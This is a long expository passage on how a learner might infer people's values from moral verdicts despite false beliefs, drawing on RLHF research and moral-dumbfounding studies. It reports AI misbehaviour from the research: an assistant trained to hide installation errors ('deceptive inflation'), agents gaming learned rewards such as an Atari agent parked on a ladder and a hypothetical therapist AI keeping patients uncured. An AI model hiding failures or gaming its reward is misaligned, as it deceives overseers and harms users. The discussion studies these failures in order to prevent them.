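Much of the later work concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common method of training AI systems. People compare pairs of examples of a system's behaviour, a learning algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train the system to score well on that function. Fitting the function requires a rule that connects people's choices to their values. Most rules give each example a score and assume that people usually choose the higher-scoring example, and do so more reliably when the gap is bigger.

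*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) compares three scoring rules using a robot that should quickly reach treasure on a grid. The robot loses one point for each step. Path A is one step to the left, away from the treasure, and path B is two steps towards it. Someone who understands the grid would probably prefer B. But someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, would prefer A because it seems to lead almost straight to the treasure.

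| Scoring rule | A path's score | What happens if the person wrongly believes in wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards along the path | The rule ignores beliefs, so A scores −1 and B scores −2 for everyone |
| Cumulative advantage | How far each step falls short of the best available step, added up | A learner that knows the walls are solid infers a large reward on the left |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards along the path, plus the person's estimate of what will follow from its last square | The learner infers a high estimate for the left edge and leaves the rewards alone |

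Bootstrapped return separates the person's goals, which are in the rewards *r*, from their beliefs, which affect only the estimates *V*. The learner can tell these apart because a square contributes only its reward to paths that pass through it and only its estimate to paths that end there. If a person likes paths that end at the left edge but sees no merit in passing through it, they must value the left edge only for what they think comes next.

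Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this from two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between complete, endless futures, including gambles between them. The second is that the person has one picture, possibly mistaken, of how the world works and how the agent will behave, and prefers one path to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. It follows that some pair of rewards and estimates reproduces all the person's choices between paths, and that the rewards in every such pair represent the person's real preferences between futures.

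The second assumption partly requires the person to believe that where a path ends does not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. This matters for moral verdicts because some people who make them do not meet this condition, such as an inquisitor who thought heresy damned people forever.

To see how much data the method needs, the researchers simulated two people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew that walls blocked movement at the edges, while the other believed that moving off one edge led to the opposite edge, and so put a high value on all the corners. From about 15,000 comparisons of short paths, the learner identified their shared goal and recovered the rewards with a typical error of 0.1, on a scale where the worst square is 0 and the best is 1. That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, and learning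 became much slower when the researchers multiplied one person's estimates by two, four and eight.

They could speed it up by comparing only paths that end on the same square. Whatever the person believes will happen next, they believe it about both paths, so the estimate cancels:

[rewards along A + *V*(end)] − [rewards along B + *V*(end)] = rewards along A − rewards along B

Suppose someone says they support the death penalty only because it deters murder. The learner could ask them to choose between two ten-year histories of a country, one with executions and one without, that have the same number of murders and the same conditions at the end. Since the murders are equal, a belief in deterrence gives them no reason to prefer either history. If they still prefer the one with executions, they seem to value executions for some other reason.

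Whether a learner can recover people's values also depends on how they judge. A learner that uses bootstrapped return works even if people ignore the future, because it can set every estimate to zero. But if people judge each step against the best step they think was available, and their beliefs are wrong, none of the three rules recovers their values. Moral verdicts may well work this way, since calling an act wrong usually implies that the person should have done something else. Asking people which of two histories is better, with the outcomes included, is probably safer than asking whether an act was right.

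People can also correct false beliefs about consequences by acting and seeing what happens. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. If the observer knows only that the person's mistakes become negligible on average, it can work out which action is best for them by guessing that it is whatever they did last. However, no method is guaranteed to recover how much they value the alternatives. If the person's estimates become accurate and their choices are random in a known way, with nearly equal options chosen nearly equally often, the observer can also infer the sizes of the rewards from how often the person chooses each option. Both results require the person to experience the consequences, so they may not apply to Ana, who could boil lobsters for decades without finding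 out whether they feel anything.

### When a learner treats means as ends

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider what happens when a learner fails to separate rewards from estimates. In their example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, but in the second, eating vegetables is only an instrumental goal.

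A small amount of confusion can produce the worst possible outcome, even though it might seem harmless or even helpful because it rewards a system for making progress. The researchers showed this in an environment with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where nothing happens. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 unit of reward for each moment it spends there. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, collect a large reward *M* and return to the common state.

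Suppose ε is 0.01 and *M* is 100. The "value" column below gives the future reward a well-informed person would expect from each state, relative to the common state. The last column is a reward function made of 95 parts true reward and 5 parts value.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

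An agent that always moves on earns a true average of 0.97 per moment, the best possible. Under the mixed reward, moving on earns only about 1.02 per moment, because the agent then waits so long in the common state, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 3.9. So an agent that maximises the mixed reward stays there forever, with a true average of −1, the worst possible. With these numbers, a mixed reward that is a little over 2% value is enough to cause this. The paper's theorem is that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, has this result once *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

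The usual training method can produce far more mixing than that. Suppose the learner assumes that people choose by partial return, but they actually choose by bootstrapped return, and they are comparing single steps from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels, so the options differ only in what the person expects to follow. The learner can only attribute this difference to the rewards, so with enough data it learns the person's estimates and nothing else. When people instead compare paths with a common end, the estimates cancel and the rewards remain.

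Something similar has happened in practice. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It learns to treat getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute as rewarding, and keeps arranging one-minute successes because a cured patient would leave.

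The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and the authors doubt that real learned rewards will be exact mixtures of reward and value. They expect similar trouble wherever what people want can happen only rarely but something that leads to it is easy to repeat. Many moral cases fit this pattern. For example, if people approve of punishment because they think it prevents crime, a learner that gave punishment even a little value of its own could get reward much more easily by punishing than by preventing crime.

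### False beliefs about the case itself

In the grid, both simulated people see what the robot does and disagree only about what will happen next, whereas Ana is mistaken about what is happening in the pot. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of error in people who see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Someone who sees no message can't tell whether the assistant left the computer alone or hid a failed installation. If they assume it left the computer alone, they prefer a hidden failure to a visible one, and training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

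Their model adds one step to the usual account of choice. From what a person sees, *o*, they form a belief *B* about what actually happened, *s*. They then judge what they saw by its expected worth:

apparent worth of *o* = the sum over all *s* of *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*)

*G*(*s*) is what the event would be worth to the person if they knew about it. Standard training ignores this step and so rewards a system for looking good. Lang and his co-authors prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happened, a system trained this way either behaves as well as possible or shows at least one of two faults. *Deceptive inflation* is making results look better than they are. *Overjustification* is sacrificing some of what people value to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering the output with needlessly detailed logs.

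They then ask how much a learner could infer if it knew *B*. Sometimes the feedback determines *G* except for a constant that makes no difference. In other cases it leaves an *ambiguity*, the set of changes to *G* that would not alter any of the person's feedback. Ana gives a painful boiling a probability of 0.05 and a painless one 0.95. Adding 19 to the worth of a painful boiling and subtracting 1 from the worth of a painless one would not change her rating of boiling a lobster, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1. The learner cannot work out which version is right from more ratings of the same act, and Lang and colleagues show that a system acting on the wrong one can do arbitrarily badly.

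In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in terms of features, such as how frightening a story is or whether a program has a security flaw. Writing down a person's probability for every possible course of events would be infeasible, and people surely don't think that way. In their model, each feature has a weight for how much the person likes or dislikes it. An event's real worth is the sum of its actual features, each multiplied by its weight. The person's rating uses the same weights, but with the features they *believe* the event has. If the person's beliefs are known, the learner can solve for the weights from the ratings and then apply them to the actual features.

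### Ana rates a lobster and a rabbit

Suppose Ana gives boiling a lobster alive a rating of +15 and boiling a rabbit alive −80, where a positive rating means permissible. She thinks the lobster feels pain with probability 0.05 and is certain that the rabbit does. The meal is worth the same to her in both cases. With *h* for the weight she gives to pain and *b* for the benefit, as before, her ratings give two equations:

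*b* − 0.05*h* = 15

*b* − *h* = −80

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.95*h* = 95. So *h* is 100 and *b* is 20, meaning pain counts for −100 and the meal for +20. The learner can now put in the accurate credence of 0.5, which gives 20 − 50 = −30, so her informed verdict is "wrong".

If the learner wrongly assumes that Ana already has the accurate credence, the first equation becomes *b* − 0.5*h* = 15, and the solution is −190 for pain and +110 for the meal. These weights make Ana's concern about pain look nearly twice as strong as it is and greatly overstate how much she values the meal. The learner's estimate of her informed verdict is then 110 − 95 = +15, the same as her original rating. A learner that assumes a person's beliefs are accurate makes no correction for false ones, so if its weights fit the person's ratings, it will always reproduce their mistakes.

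The learner's belief model, its account of what Ana believes about the case, doesn't have to be perfect:

| Credence the learner attributes to Ana | Pain | Meal | Predicted rating at 0.5 | Informed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −96 | +16 | −32 | wrong |
| 0.05 (correct) | −100 | +20 | −30 | wrong |
| 0.3 | −136 | +56 | −12 | wrong |
| 0.5 | −190 | +110 | +15 | permissible |

The verdict is correct for any attributed credence below about 0.41. When the learner had only Ana's switching point for lobsters, mistaking 0.05 for 0.01 multiplied the estimate of her weight by five. Here the same mistake changes the estimate by 4 percent, because it depends mostly on the rabbit, about which she has no doubts.

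Other researchers have studied such errors in general. Lang and his co-authors also have a robustness result. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces how a wrong model of the environment leads to wrong beliefs about the current state, then to wrong features and then to a wrong reward function. It also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features. But even a small error in the weights can be harmful, as in the three-state environment.

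### Which cases the learner needs

The rabbit was essential because if Ana had rated only cases about lobsters, crabs and shrimps, and gave each animal a 0.05 chance of feeling pain, the learner would have had the same equation three times. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when the ratings leave no ambiguity about what any event is worth. A sufficient condition is that adding and subtracting multiples of the features the person believes they see in the rated cases can produce the actual features of every possible event. In particular, if a feature matters and can occur, the person must at least sometimes believe that it is there.

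They illustrate this with a reviewer who rates blocks of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If none of the other blocks has a flaw the reviewer can see, the ratings contain no information about how the reviewer feels about flaws. A reward function that favours flaws then fits the ratings as well as the true one. Adding one block with an obvious flaw removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misses the hidden one. A learner can therefore infer values from people who make mistakes, as long as it has information about which mistakes they make and enough cases where they see the relevant feature.

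A learner's assumptions about a person's values can make up for missing cases. In another of the paper's examples, a child rates stories with four features. Four well-chosen stories are enough to find the four weights, and three are enough if the learner already knows that children who like frightening stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. But such assumptions can be wrong. The calculation for Ana assumes that she gives pain the same weight in a lobster as in a rabbit. If she instead cared nothing about pain in lobsters, valued the meal at 15 and gave a rabbit's pain a weight of 95, both ratings would be the same, but correcting her belief about lobsters would not change either rating. Many people care more about mammals, so the assumption could easily be false, and the learner cannot test it with these two ratings.

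Lang and Forré show that the learner can replace the true belief model with one that *covers* it. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the person might have, it has weights of its own that produce the same ratings and the same real worths. If the covering model is also complete, any weights that fit the ratings give the correct real worths. The model's features can differ from the ones the person thinks in.

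One proposal for inferring beliefs and values together uses large AI models, whose internal activity seems to contain many human concepts in a form that simple linear methods can read. The learner would use two versions of these concepts, one representing what is really in a case and the other what the person thinks is in it. Developers would fit weights on the concepts to the person's ratings using the second version, then apply those weights to the first. To get the second version, they might instruct the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, retrain it to do so, or use an earlier, less capable copy that might share people's blind spots. If people see only part of the information, developers could give the same model only what the person saw.

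Lang and Forré call the attempt to imitate people's beliefs the most speculative part of the plan. A model that has learned to answer like a misinformed person may still represent the truth internally. If its imitation of Ana represented the lobster's chance of pain as 0.5, the learner would again infer −190 for pain and +110 for the meal. Imitating a *typical* person causes a different problem. Carla puts the lobster's chance of pain at 0.5 and would rate the lobster −30 and the rabbit −80. If the learner used a typical credence of 0.05 for her instead, it would infer about −53 for pain and −27 for the meal. The negative value for the meal would wrongly imply that she objects to the dinner even when nothing suffers. The method requires each judge's own beliefs, and the proposal does not yet include a way to find them.

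### Beliefs about the AI system's abilities

Some verdicts depend on what people believe about the system they are judging. Someone who says it would be wrong to let a robot operate on a patient may think that robots are clumsy or that only a human should hold the knife. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) examine this kind of belief in labelers, the people who compare examples of behaviour for training. Suppose a car can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland, and the cliff road is better for a perfect driver. If a labeler prefers the cliff road because they overestimate the car's driving ability, training may teach a mediocre driver to go near the edge.

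In their model, labelers judge each step by how well it would turn out if the agent then behaved as they expect. The researchers call a set of beliefs ideal if it leads to the best agent that training on the available comparisons can produce. They prove that if a labeler's estimate of how good one action is differs from the ideal by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much later rewards count. This limit can be very large when γ is close to 1. The proof assumes that labelers choose without noise and that the agent stores a separate decision for every state, so an error about one state doesn't spread to others.

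The test used simulated labelers and an agent on a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the labelers had their own belief about how often this happened. The table gives the average score after training.

| Randomness labelers assumed | Agent's actual randomness: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
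| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. In the fourth, labelers who wrongly believed the agent was perfect did better than those with accurate beliefs. Labelers who trusted a very clumsy agent taught it to walk beside the cliffs, and it often fell off.

The researchers also ran a study with real people, who compared 15 pairs of videos of a self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious style of driving, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Those who had seen the crashes chose the cautious driving more often than those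 who had seen good driving. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015) but small, and neither group differed significantly from the third.

The crash video seems to have changed people's beliefs, since they wrote less favourably about the car's skills after watching it, according to ratings by the language model GPT-4. It may also have changed their values by making them care more about safety, at least for a while, but the study did not measure this. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers representative examples of what the system currently does, and they warn that developers could use the same technique to mislead labelers by hiding the system's failures.

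### From small grids to moral verdicts

The negative results carry over to moral verdicts fairly well. If perfectly consistent simulated people leave an ambiguity in a tiny environment, as when Ana rates only lobsters, inconsistent real people will not remove it by answering more questions. The positive results depend on what the researchers supplied. In most of the experiments, the learner knew exactly how the simulated people turned beliefs and values into choices, because the researchers had programmed them. Earlier work on planners and rewards showed that a learner can't get this knowledge from behaviour alone.

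Marklund and Van Roy's method assumes that the things people care about are visible in the path, such as whether the robot is on the treasure. A lobster's pain is not visible in this way. If the learner's description of the world includes "boiling a lobster" but not "a lobster in pain", even bootstrapped return will record boiling as good, because Ana approves of it for what she thinks happens during the boiling, not for what follows. The method can separate values from beliefs about consequences, but separating them from beliefs about capacities requires something like Lang and Forré's features.

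Using features, in turn, requires a complete list of what matters to the person. Suppose 30 points of Ana's objection to boiling the rabbit come from fondness, because she kept rabbits as a child. Her real weight for pain would then be about 68, but a learner with no feature for fondness would still infer 100. A sum of weighted features will also misdescribe people who think no benefit can excuse cruelty, unless the sum includes a special feature for cruelty.

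The researchers also knew that the grid's walls were solid, so they could say which simulated person was mistaken. For lobsters, someone has to supply the accurate credence. An error in that credence would affect every informed verdict the learner works out, no matter how well it had inferred people's weights.

Researchers could test the approach on real people without settling what lobsters feel, using an experiment that none of these studies ran. They would ask a group for their beliefs and ratings, fit each person's weights, and predict who would change their verdict on learning some well-established fact, and in which direction. Then they would tell a random half of the group the fact and check whether the predictions held.

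## Testing a verdict by varying the facts of the case

The learner inferred how much weight Ana gives to pain from her ratings of a boiled lobster and a boiled rabbit, but it had to assume that she gives pain the same weight in both animals. Someone who didn't care about pain in lobsters could have given the same two ratings. A value learner can often tell two such people apart by changing one fact in the case and asking for another verdict. If the verdict changes when only that fact has changed, the original verdict rested on a belief about that fact.

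It is easy to change one fact in the description of a case, but harder to do so without also changing what the judge assumes about the other facts. The learner also has to know which facts to change, and the easiest way to find out is to ask people why they judge as they do.

### Asking people for their reasons

The facts people mention when they explain a verdict may not be the facts it depends on, as with Ana and Ben. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *Moral Psychology* that people make moral judgments much as they make aesthetic ones, quickly and intuitively, and make up reasons afterwards if someone asks. He thinks reasoning affects moral judgment mainly when people reason with one another.

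Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, gives the example of someone who says that cockroaches are awful and that we ought to exterminate them. When a friend asks why, he says they spread disease. His argument is valid if we add the premise that we ought to exterminate anything that spreads disease. But Smyth thinks a typical person who talks like this finds cockroaches disgusting, and would still want them dead after seeing good evidence that they don't spread disease. The speaker may not even accept the added premise, and may have mentioned disease because he expected his friend to care about it.

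Smyth's target is the popular view that false factual beliefs explain most moral disagreement. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, for instance, traces Aristotle's defence of slavery to a false belief that non-Greeks were so inferior mentally that slavery was good for them. Smyth objects that Wedgwood offers no evidence that this belief explains the verdict. (He has the same doubt about the death penalty, and expects most of its supporters to keep their view even if they stopped believing that it deters crime.)

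To illustrate how rarely such explanations might work, Smyth supposes that 75 percent of moral beliefs come from gut intuition and the other 25 percent from factual beliefs. For any two moral beliefs, the chances are then:

both come from intuition: 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%

both come from factual beliefs: 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 6%

He concludes that factual ignorance can definitively explain only about 6 percent of moral disagreements. He considers the 75 percent figure conservative because Haidt and Fredrik Björklund say their intuitive model describes the great majority of moral judgments.

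The 6 percent figure leaves out the 37.5 percent of pairs in which one belief comes from intuition and the other from factual beliefs. Smyth accepts in a footnote that factual ignorance can explain some of these disagreements. If Carla condemned boiling lobsters from gut feeling and Ana allowed it because of a false belief, correcting Ana would end their disagreement. So on Smyth's own assumptions, the share of disagreements that factual error might explain ranges from 6 to 44 percent.

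The calculation also treats people who disagree as if they were a random pair, which they are not. Suppose that people's intuitions are mostly alike, while their factual beliefs vary a lot. The disagreement rates in this table are invented:

| Where the two verdicts come from | Share of all pairs | How often such pairs disagree | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from factual beliefs | 6.25% | 40% | 16% |
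| One from each | 37.5% | 20% | 48% |
| Both from intuition | 56.25% | 10% | 36% |

If we swap the 40 and 10 percent rates, the share of disagreements in which both verdicts come from factual beliefs falls to 2 percent. Nobody knows the real rates, and they surely differ between topics.

A bigger problem is the assumption that each verdict comes from either intuition or factual beliefs, when it can depend on both. In the lobster example, a feeling might determine how much the pain matters, and a belief how likely it is. Someone who thinks a mushroom is deadly may recoil from a plate of it without any reasoning, but would stop once they learned the species was harmless. Haidt's theory is about how people arrive at verdicts, whereas whether a verdict rests on a belief depends on what the judge would say without that belief. Even if every verdict were a quick intuition, a large share could still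 rest on factual beliefs.

Studies also provide direct evidence that reasons can influence verdicts. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) cites Tania Lombrozo's finding that people's agreement with a moral principle predicts their verdicts across a range of dilemmas. It also cites a finding by Zachary Horne and colleagues that reminding people of a principle they accept can lead many of them to change their verdicts. But in earlier experiments by Stanley and others, people rarely changed their minds after considering reasons against their decisions, and they ended up more confident.

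The reasons people state are still an unreliable guide to what their verdicts depend on. The man who hates cockroaches may cite a belief that makes no difference to his verdict, and he may leave out beliefs that do, such as that cockroaches feel no pain, because they seem too obvious to mention. A learner should vary the facts he mentions and some that he didn't.

### Stipulating the facts

Next, the learner can describe a case in which the fact is settled. If the man would still exterminate cockroaches that carry no disease, his verdict does not depend on his belief about disease.

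Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, used this method in interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia. In their best-known story, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark have sex once while on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the experience, decide not to repeat it and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody is harmed. When students said the act was wrong and gave a reason, the interviewer argued against that reason, mainly by pointing out that the act had harmed nobody.

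At first, 20 percent of the students said the act was acceptable, and by the end 32 percent did. Many of the others ran out of reasons and said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, meaning that someone stubbornly keeps a moral judgment, and is puzzled by it, without reasons to support it. A value learner might conclude that most people object to incest itself, and that no belief about harm affects their verdict.

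That conclusion depends on the students having believed the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable they found parts of it, from 0 to 100. The couple keeping the secret received an average rating of 83. But the relationship not suffering averaged only 25, and there being no bad consequences for the couple or those close to them averaged 20. Every student rated at least one part of the story 40 or lower.

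The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. Nineteen of these heard the interviewer's argument that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. In total, 17 students withdrew at least one of their reasons, and 15 said they had no strong reason but just felt that the act was wrong. They looked dumbfounded, but the argument had hardly affected what they believed, since all 21 said afterwards that they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

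In a third study, Royzman and his co-authors looked for people who had no reason for condemning the act. They surveyed 53 students three times over a semester, asking about the act four weeks before asking about their beliefs, so that the students would be less likely to adjust one answer to fit the other. Only 14 students both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the act. In later interviews, one withdrew the verdict, another gave up the principle about harmless acts, and a third explained that he had only meant to report what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

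### Does anyone judge without a reason?

Royzman's team counted students as having a reason for their verdict if they doubted that the act was harmless or agreed that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues object that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the verdict. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. When his friend John adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat agrees with this reason, but he had decided before he heard it. They also point out that the interviews that reduced the number of dumbfounded students from four to one pressured the students to be consistent.

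In their own studies, participants read the Julie and Mark story online, wrote down their reasons and read counterarguments. The researchers counted people as dumbfounded if they then chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". Their results depended heavily on whom they excluded for having a reason:

| People included in the count | Dumbfounded, first study | Dumbfounded, largest study |
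|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 | 88 of 502 |
| Those who agreed with neither kind of reason | 0 of 14 | 9 of 84 |
| Also those who agreed with a reason but had not written it down themselves | 8 of 52 | 52 of 294 |

The middle row uses the strict standard of Royzman and his co-authors, which still leaves 9 of 84 people, or about 11 percent, in the largest study. This small group is probably the best evidence that some people condemn the act without any of the reasons the researchers considered.

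McHugh and his co-authors also tested whether people apply their concern about harm consistently. In a study of 111 people, only one person who cited and agreed with a harm-based reason also condemned boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general. The researchers took this as evidence that no general principle about harm explains the verdicts. But they tested the principle that any activity that might cause harm is wrong, and few people believe that. Someone who weighs harms against benefits, as all three judges in the lobster example do, can consistently allow boxing and condemn incest, for example because they think that boxing has greater benefits or that boxers' consent matters more.

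Other studies have found dumbfounded answers outside the original group of American students. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found rates of 20 and 16 percent in two samples. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested people in China, people in India, and a third group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. For the Julie and Mark story, 17 percent of the Chinese participants and 18 percent of the Indian participants said the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. A story about a laboratory assistant who eats flesh from a discarded corpse produced higher rates, between 24 and 38 percent.

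These surveys counted everyone who gave that answer, including people who may have doubted that the act was harmless. One result suggests that the answer is weak evidence that a verdict doesn't depend on harm. The 181 Indian participants also judged a man who pushes someone off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In that case, 47 of the participants said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason, though they presumably cared that the man killed someone.

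### What a stipulation leaves open

People who accept every detail of the Julie and Mark story can still have a harm-based reason to condemn the couple. In the story things turn out well, but the couple could not have known that they would. Stanley and colleagues compare them to a drunk driver who gets home safely, whom most of us would still condemn for the risk. In a survey of 238 people about a version of the story with first cousins, those who thought the act more likely to have caused harm tended to judge it more wrong (the correlation was 0.64).

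An experiment with 636 people tested whether thinking about risk affects verdicts. Some participants read about three ways the act could have led to harm, for example by damaging the couple's relationship. The others read about three irrelevant changes, such as a holiday in Switzerland instead of France. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group gave the act an average wrongness rating of 5.04, and the second group 4.57. For a story about cannibalism, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11.

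These effects are real but small. In another of their surveys about the cousins, disgust also correlated more strongly with the verdict (0.80) than perceived risk did (0.61). The reminders may have made people feel worse about the act as well as changing their estimates of the risk. Still, the experiment shows that harm continues to affect people's judgments when the case stipulates a good outcome.

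People also draw conclusions about character. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants were less likely to become dumbfounded when justifying a judgment of a person who did something harmless but offensive than when justifying a judgment of the act itself. Someone who hears that a man enjoys watching lobsters boil may think worse of him even if the lobsters feel nothing, because they suspect he would treat other animals badly. A learner that only stipulates that the lobsters feel no pain leaves that suspicion in place.

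A learner can deal with some of these problems by asking people what they believed while judging the imagined case. Suppose the learner tells Ana that a particular lobster certainly feels pain. She tries to accept this, but finds it so strange that her credence rises only from 0.05 to 0.15. The expected harm is now 15, which is still below the benefit of 20, so she says "permissible". If the learner assumes she accepted the stipulation, it will infer that her weight for pain is at most 20 and mistake her for someone like Ben.

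If the learner instead asks how likely she really thought the pain was, and varies the benefit until she switches verdicts at 15, it can divide 15 by her reported probability of 0.15 to recover her weight of 100. This works even though she rejected most of the stipulation, as long as she can report roughly how much of it she accepted. The learner should also stipulate the risk that people faced when they acted, not just how things turned out.

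### Giving the same capacity to different beings

Many people care more about humans than about other animals. This may be because they believe humans have richer mental lives, in which case new evidence about animal minds could change their verdicts. Or they may simply favour their own species. To tell these reasons apart, a learner can describe a human and an animal with the same mental capacities and ask people which to help. It can also keep the species the same and vary the capacities.

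Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and colleagues took this approach in *Humans first* (2022), which reports six studies with more than 2,000 participants. Most participants prioritized humans over animals even when the animals were described as having equal or more advanced mental capacities. They did so whether the description was about particular individuals or what is typical of the species. So for most people, beliefs about mental capacities cannot fully explain why they prioritize humans.

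Beliefs about mental capacities seem to explain part of the preference for humans over animals. In the studies, other things equal, participants gave more moral weight to individuals with higher capacities, and they treated capacities as more important in animals than in humans. A learner should therefore expect evidence about animal minds to change some verdicts but leave many people favouring humans. The preference also reflected different values. Many participants thought members of any species should put their own kind first, while some thought humans are simply worth more.

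A comparison like this is less distorted by doubt than a single stipulation. If people doubt both descriptions equally, the doubt lowers both answers by the same proportion, so it cannot alone make one being seem more important. The comparison also distinguishes Ana from someone who gives the same two ratings but doesn't care about pain in lobsters. If the learner asks about a lobster that certainly feels the same pain as the rabbit, Ana's rating falls to 20 − 100, or −80, while the other person's stays at +15.

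But people may doubt one description more than the other. Suppose Ana fully believes that the rabbit feels pain but can only raise her credence for the lobster to 0.6. She will then switch verdicts at a benefit of 100 for the rabbit and 60 for the lobster. She will seem to care 40 percent less about pain in lobsters, even though she cares just as much. The same could happen with a chimpanzee described as having a more advanced mind than a human's. Some of the people who favoured the human may not have believed that description.

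The comparison also controls only for the capacities it mentions. Someone might save the human because a human is more likely to have relatives who will grieve, or because they believe that only humans have souls. Their preference would then depend on another belief, and the learner would have to vary that belief too before calling the preference a genuine value difference.

### The same act in different cultures

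Comparisons between cultures keep the act the same and vary the people who judge it. They can uncover moral differences that nobody would have thought to put into a survey. The main difficulty is establishing that people in both cultures have the same beliefs about the act.

The psychologist Karl Duncker argued in *Ethical Relativity?* (1939) that different moral verdicts often don't reflect different values. Medieval moralists condemned charging interest on loans when borrowers were typically in need. Later generations accepted it when borrowers typically used the money to make a profit. The same outward act had come to mean something else, so people could change their verdict without changing their values. Solomon Asch, another psychologist, discussed societies in which children kill their ageing parents. If people there believe that the dead forever keep the state of health they died in,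 a son who kills his father before the father becomes frail may be trying to do him a great kindness.

Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi, reported that their children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom survived for long. One informant told him that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain this tolerance, such as that birds feel no pain or that an afterlife makes up for their suffering. He found none, and thought that the Hopi, if anything, saw animals as closer to humans than white Americans did. He therefore attributed the difference between Hopi and white American moral views to basic attitudes.

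In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams doubted that an outsider could establish that two groups understand an act in the same way, as Brandt's conclusion requires. His failure to find a relevant belief is some evidence that there was none, but he may not have asked the right question. Moody-Adams also stressed that cultures are not unified or clearly separate, so a few informants cannot speak for all the Hopi. Smyth replies that this second objection does not affect philosophers who argue from moral disagreement, because they need only disagreement between individuals. It is also less of a problem for a value learner, which can ask each person about their own beliefs.

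There is better evidence for the case that Doris and Plakias rely on, white Southerners' greater tolerance of violent responses to insults. Some of it comes from a field experiment by Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who sent employers around the United States letters from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version the applicant had killed a man who boasted in public about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée, and in the other he had stolen cars. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. The replies to the thief make it unlikely that these employers were just kinder to everyone with a conviction.

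The experiment didn't measure the employers' factual beliefs, but the usual explanation of the difference starts with such a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, herders known for violent retaliation were less likely to have their cattle stolen. Approval of retaliation may therefore have once rested on an accurate belief about what would happen to people who let an insult pass. Southerners today may have inherited the approval without the belief, which would make the difference one of values. Or they may still believe that ignoring insults invites worse treatment. A learner could ask them to judge a case in which nobody will ever hear about the insult or the response. If they still approve of retaliation, their verdict doesn't rest on a belief about reputation.

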